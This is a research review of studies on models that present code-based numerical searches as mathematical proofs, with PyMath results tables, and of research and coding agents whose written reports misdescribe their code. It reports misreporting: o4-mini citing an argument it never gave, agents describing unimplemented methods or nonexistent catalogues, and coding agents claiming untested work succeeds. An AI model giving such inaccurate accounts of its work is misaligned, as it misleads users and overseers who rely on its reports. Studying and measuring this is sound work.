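Their main example comes from the 2017 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find the minimum of

a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4)

where a, b, c and d are non-negative and add up to 4. The answer is 2/3, for example at a = b = 2 and c = d = 0. A model with a code interpreter reached it like this:

1. It noted that the expression equals 1 if only one variable is nonzero.
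2. It noted that the expression equals 0.8 if all four variables are equal.
3. It ran a numerical check, which found 2/3 at a = 2.
4. It tried other patterns and random points, found nothing smaller, and concluded that the global minimum is 2/3.

Step 3 shows that the minimum is at most 2/3, because the expression takes that value somewhere. Step 4 does not show that it is at least 2/3, because a smaller value could lie between the sampled points. A proof by Titu Andreescu, which Random Math reproduces, fills the gap. Since b³ + 4 ≥ 3b²,

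a/(b³ + 4) = a/4 − ab³/(4(b³ + 4)) ≥ a/4 − ab/12

Adding the four inequalities of this kind shows that the whole expression is at least 1 − (a + c)(b + d)/12. The two brackets add up to 4, so their product is at most 4, and the expression is at least 1 − 4/12 = 2/3.

Without the interpreter, the same model used calculus. It found the critical point where all variables are equal and compared it with the boundary, where at least one variable is zero. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues present this as the sound solution, but the abbreviated version they print also has a gap, because it considers only the symmetric critical point and a lower value might occur at an asymmetric one.

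### When a search is enough

A search can be part of a valid proof. In another example from the same paper, Gemini-2.5-Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Its script checked starting numbers n up to a limit and found solutions at n = 1, 2 and 6. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

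One more line, giving a bound on n, would have made the search conclusive. The two products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2, and the third is at most (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20. The sum is therefore larger than the third product whenever n is above 6, so only six values of n need checking.

o4-mini made a worse error on a problem about a chess piece that moves like a king but never within its column. It correctly answered that the piece can visit at most 43 squares of a 7 × 7 board without repeating one. To justify the limit, it appealed to a "sharper" counting argument that it never gave. The real argument is short. Every move changes the column by one, so the piece alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns contain 21 squares, so it can visit at most 22 in the odd columns, or 43 in total.

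*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) distinguishes four uses of code in mathematics: working out small cases to find a pattern, searching a large set of candidates, doing exact calculations, and checking a derived result. All four uses are legitimate, but a model is wrong to treat a pattern or an incomplete search as proof.

### The PyMath test

To measure how common this is, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems. GPT-5 selected problems for which it judged Python to be helpful but not sufficient. The researchers used 1,000 problems for evaluation and the rest for training. Seven models from 2025 or earlier attempted the evaluation problems with and without a code interpreter, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared the solutions on four measures:

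- **Final-answer accuracy:** the share of problems with a correct final answer.
- **Miss rate:** the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks.
- **Win rate:** how often GPT-5, acting as judge, finds fewer errors in one version's solution than in the other's. It scores errors of logic, assumption, strategy and algebra.
- **Step-level correctness:** a score from a process reward model, which is a model trained to rate individual steps of a solution.

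They computed the last three only for problems with correct final answers. In the table, arrows run from the unaided version to the version with the interpreter, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Used the interpreter | Accuracy | Miss rate | Step-level correctness | Win rate with the interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 16.4 | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 | 41.4 |
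| GPT-4.1 | 25.9 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 60.7 | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 | 44.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 14.3 | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 47.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.0 | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 99.8 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 | 58.6 |
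| Average | 47.3 | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 | 47.6 |

The first version of the paper gave the unaided averages as 37.6% for accuracy and 45.9% for miss rate, but the seven scores average to the figures shown here.

With the interpreter, the models gave more correct answers but weaker explanations on average, though results varied widely between models. o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 account for most of the gain in accuracy. The other five models gained only 1.3 points on average, and one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, became slightly less accurate. Step-level correctness rose for Gemini-2.0-Flash but fell by 20 points for Claude Opus 4, even though the judge clearly preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with the interpreter. Only the miss rate changed in the same direction for all seven models.

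Code use does not explain these differences well. The judge's preference for unaided solutions was strongest for GPT-4.1-mini, which used the interpreter on only 16.4% of problems. If the unaided version had won every comparison in which the other version ran code, and half of the rest, it would have won about 58.2% overall, slightly less than the 58.6% it actually won. Chance could account for part of this result, since the comparison covers at most 287 problems. Access to the interpreter may also change how a model writes even when it makes no call.

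In most models, the explanations got worse as the number of tool calls rose. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found no link between the quality of the explanations and the complexity of the code, but the difficulty of the problems could explain the pattern, since harder problems may require more calls and also be harder to explain. Difficulty could also affect the averages, because o4-mini solved many more problems with the interpreter. If the additional problems were harder, its solutions to them would probably have had more gaps with or without code.

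Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that logic errors became more frequent in all seven models when they used the interpreter, by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points. Algebra errors became less frequent in four models and more frequent in three. Claude Opus 4 had the largest drop in algebra errors, 10.3 points, which may be why the judge preferred its solutions with the interpreter.

### The manual audit and retraining

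Two of the researchers read 70 high-risk solutions, ten from each model, and found tool-induced myopia in 38 of them (54.3%). The researchers had picked the solutions with the highest miss rates among those that had a correct final answer, lost to the unaided solution in the judge's comparison, and contained a step that the process reward model had flagged. Because of this selection, the 54.3% does not estimate how common the fault is overall. Nearly half of the solutions that looked worst on the automatic measures did not have the fault.

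Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then retrained GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions with the same results. In each pair, they generated the preferred solution with an instruction to treat code output only as a hint. For the other, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite a passage to rely on the output and skip steps. On the evaluation problems, the retrained model's miss rate fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and the judge preferred its solutions to the original model's in 58.2% of comparisons. Its accuracy rose from 27.0% to 27.6%, only six more problems out of 1,000, and its step-level correctness fell from 85.9% to 83.3%.

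Giving the original model the same instruction, without retraining, lowered its accuracy to 25.1% and hardly changed its miss rate.

### Is it a hallucination?

A user who asks only for the minimum may not need a derivation, just as a borrower doesn't need a proof of the loan formula. The answer, 2/3, is correct and has a basis in the trace, so it is not a hallucination in the sense used here. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues argue that a correct answer can conceal flawed reasoning and so erode trust. That is a good reason to measure explanations, but not every missing derivation is a hallucination.

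Faithfulness depends on what the model claims. The model can truthfully say that a numerical search found nothing below 2/3, but writing "thus, the global minimum is 2/3" presents the search as proof. Under the ParaAgent instructions, that conclusion would probably be unfaithful, because the search results do not support it. o4-mini's appeal to an argument it never gave is more clearly unfaithful, because nothing supported its claim that the argument existed.

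The miss rate does not capture this distinction. It compares a solution with one reference solution, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that it may penalise other valid solutions. Even without tools, the models' solutions with correct answers lacked 46.2% of the reference steps. The average increase with tools was 2.6 points, or about one more missing step in every 38. THINC-4B, which Hwang and colleagues trained to reason in code, could score badly on this measure even when its reasoning is sound.

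The main judge was a language model, and some of the solutions it judged came from models in its own family. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues randomised the order of the two solutions it compared and cite evidence that such judges approximate human preferences. They also had two people label 40 problems to check how the PyMath problems were selected. Both people agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems it had labelled as helped but not solved by Python. This check did not cover the judge's comparisons of solutions.

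The process reward model provides a second measure of the reasoning, but it gave GPT-5 the lowest score of the seven unaided models and GPT-4.1-mini the highest. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty process reward models have with long reasoning. When they randomly removed a tenth of the steps from pairs of solutions that had both passed, the verdicts on the two solutions still agreed 86% of the time. This shows that the scoring is somewhat stable, but not that it is fair to solutions with code.

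Models without tools also reach correct answers by faulty reasoning. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Mahdavi and colleagues studied solutions to 455 problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the final answer was correct, the reasoning was also correct in 14.3% of cases for o3-mini, 12.5% for o1 and none for DeepSeek R1. Newer models are much better at proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports strong results on difficult proof competitions, although the models still differ in how clearly and faithfully they present a solution.

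### Written accounts of what the code did

An explanation can also describe a method that the model did not use. This is easy to check for agents that write research papers, because their code is often available. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 papers from five such systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For one of them, DeepScientist, the reported score could be reproduced in 11 of 12 papers, but the described method matched the code in only 5 of 15.

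Meng and colleagues' own system did best, with 12 of 12 scores reproduced and 14 of 15 methods matching the code. In the one mismatch, the paper described a search guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. LLM judges compared the methods with the code, and people checked only a sample of the comparisons.

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people check 96 sets of code and reports produced by research agents. The reported numbers were reproducible in 33 sets, but in 8 of those the code did not match the written claims. One report attributed an improvement to a technique that its code did not implement. Re-running the code in such a case confirms the number but does not reveal that the explanation is false.

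Some descriptions have no corresponding code. In an example from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported a robustness check based on catalogues of 30 and 14 passages, and an LLM judge gave the report full marks. The code contained no such catalogues, only 10 and 11 features that the model had scored itself.

Coding agents make similar errors when they report on finished work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 reports. It also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 11 misreported a quantity, while 56 treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. For example, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but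 the plugin hung when the user tried it.

These claims resemble the inference that a minimum found by numerical search is global. A detector based on GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the unfaithful claims when its instructions were based on the known types of error, and 60% when it was given only a general request to look for unfaithful claims.

Weaker models can be poor at this task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check coding agents' claims against their logs. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader found unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. They also found that, across 5,115 sessions, final reports mentioned about one in eleven of the agents' actions. Leaving out routine actions is reasonable, but the reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent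 had departed from it.

Outsiders often lack the records needed to check a model's written reasoning. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research systems, found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds and execution traces that show how the system produced a particular number.
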